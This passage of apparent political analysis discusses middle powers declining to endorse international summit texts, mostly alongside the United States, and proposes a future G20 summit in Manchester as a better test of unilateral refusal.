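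Middle powers that decline have also tended to do so alongside the United States. Britain did so in Paris. Argentina left the Johannesburg negotiations that the United States was boycotting, and Paraguay was the only country to join Washington in voting against the UN's scientific panel. Other governments could see each decision as siding with a superpower, and these countries may have gained some goodwill in Washington along with any they lost elsewhere. Nigeria and Türkiye are not on India's list, although both superpowers are. India may not have asked them at the right moment, and their absence attracted little attention.

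A better test would be a prominent middle power declining, alone, a text that both the United States and China had accepted. The G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027 could provide one. Britain will be asking for endorsements there, and any government that wants to decline can point out that Britain withheld its own endorsement in Paris.
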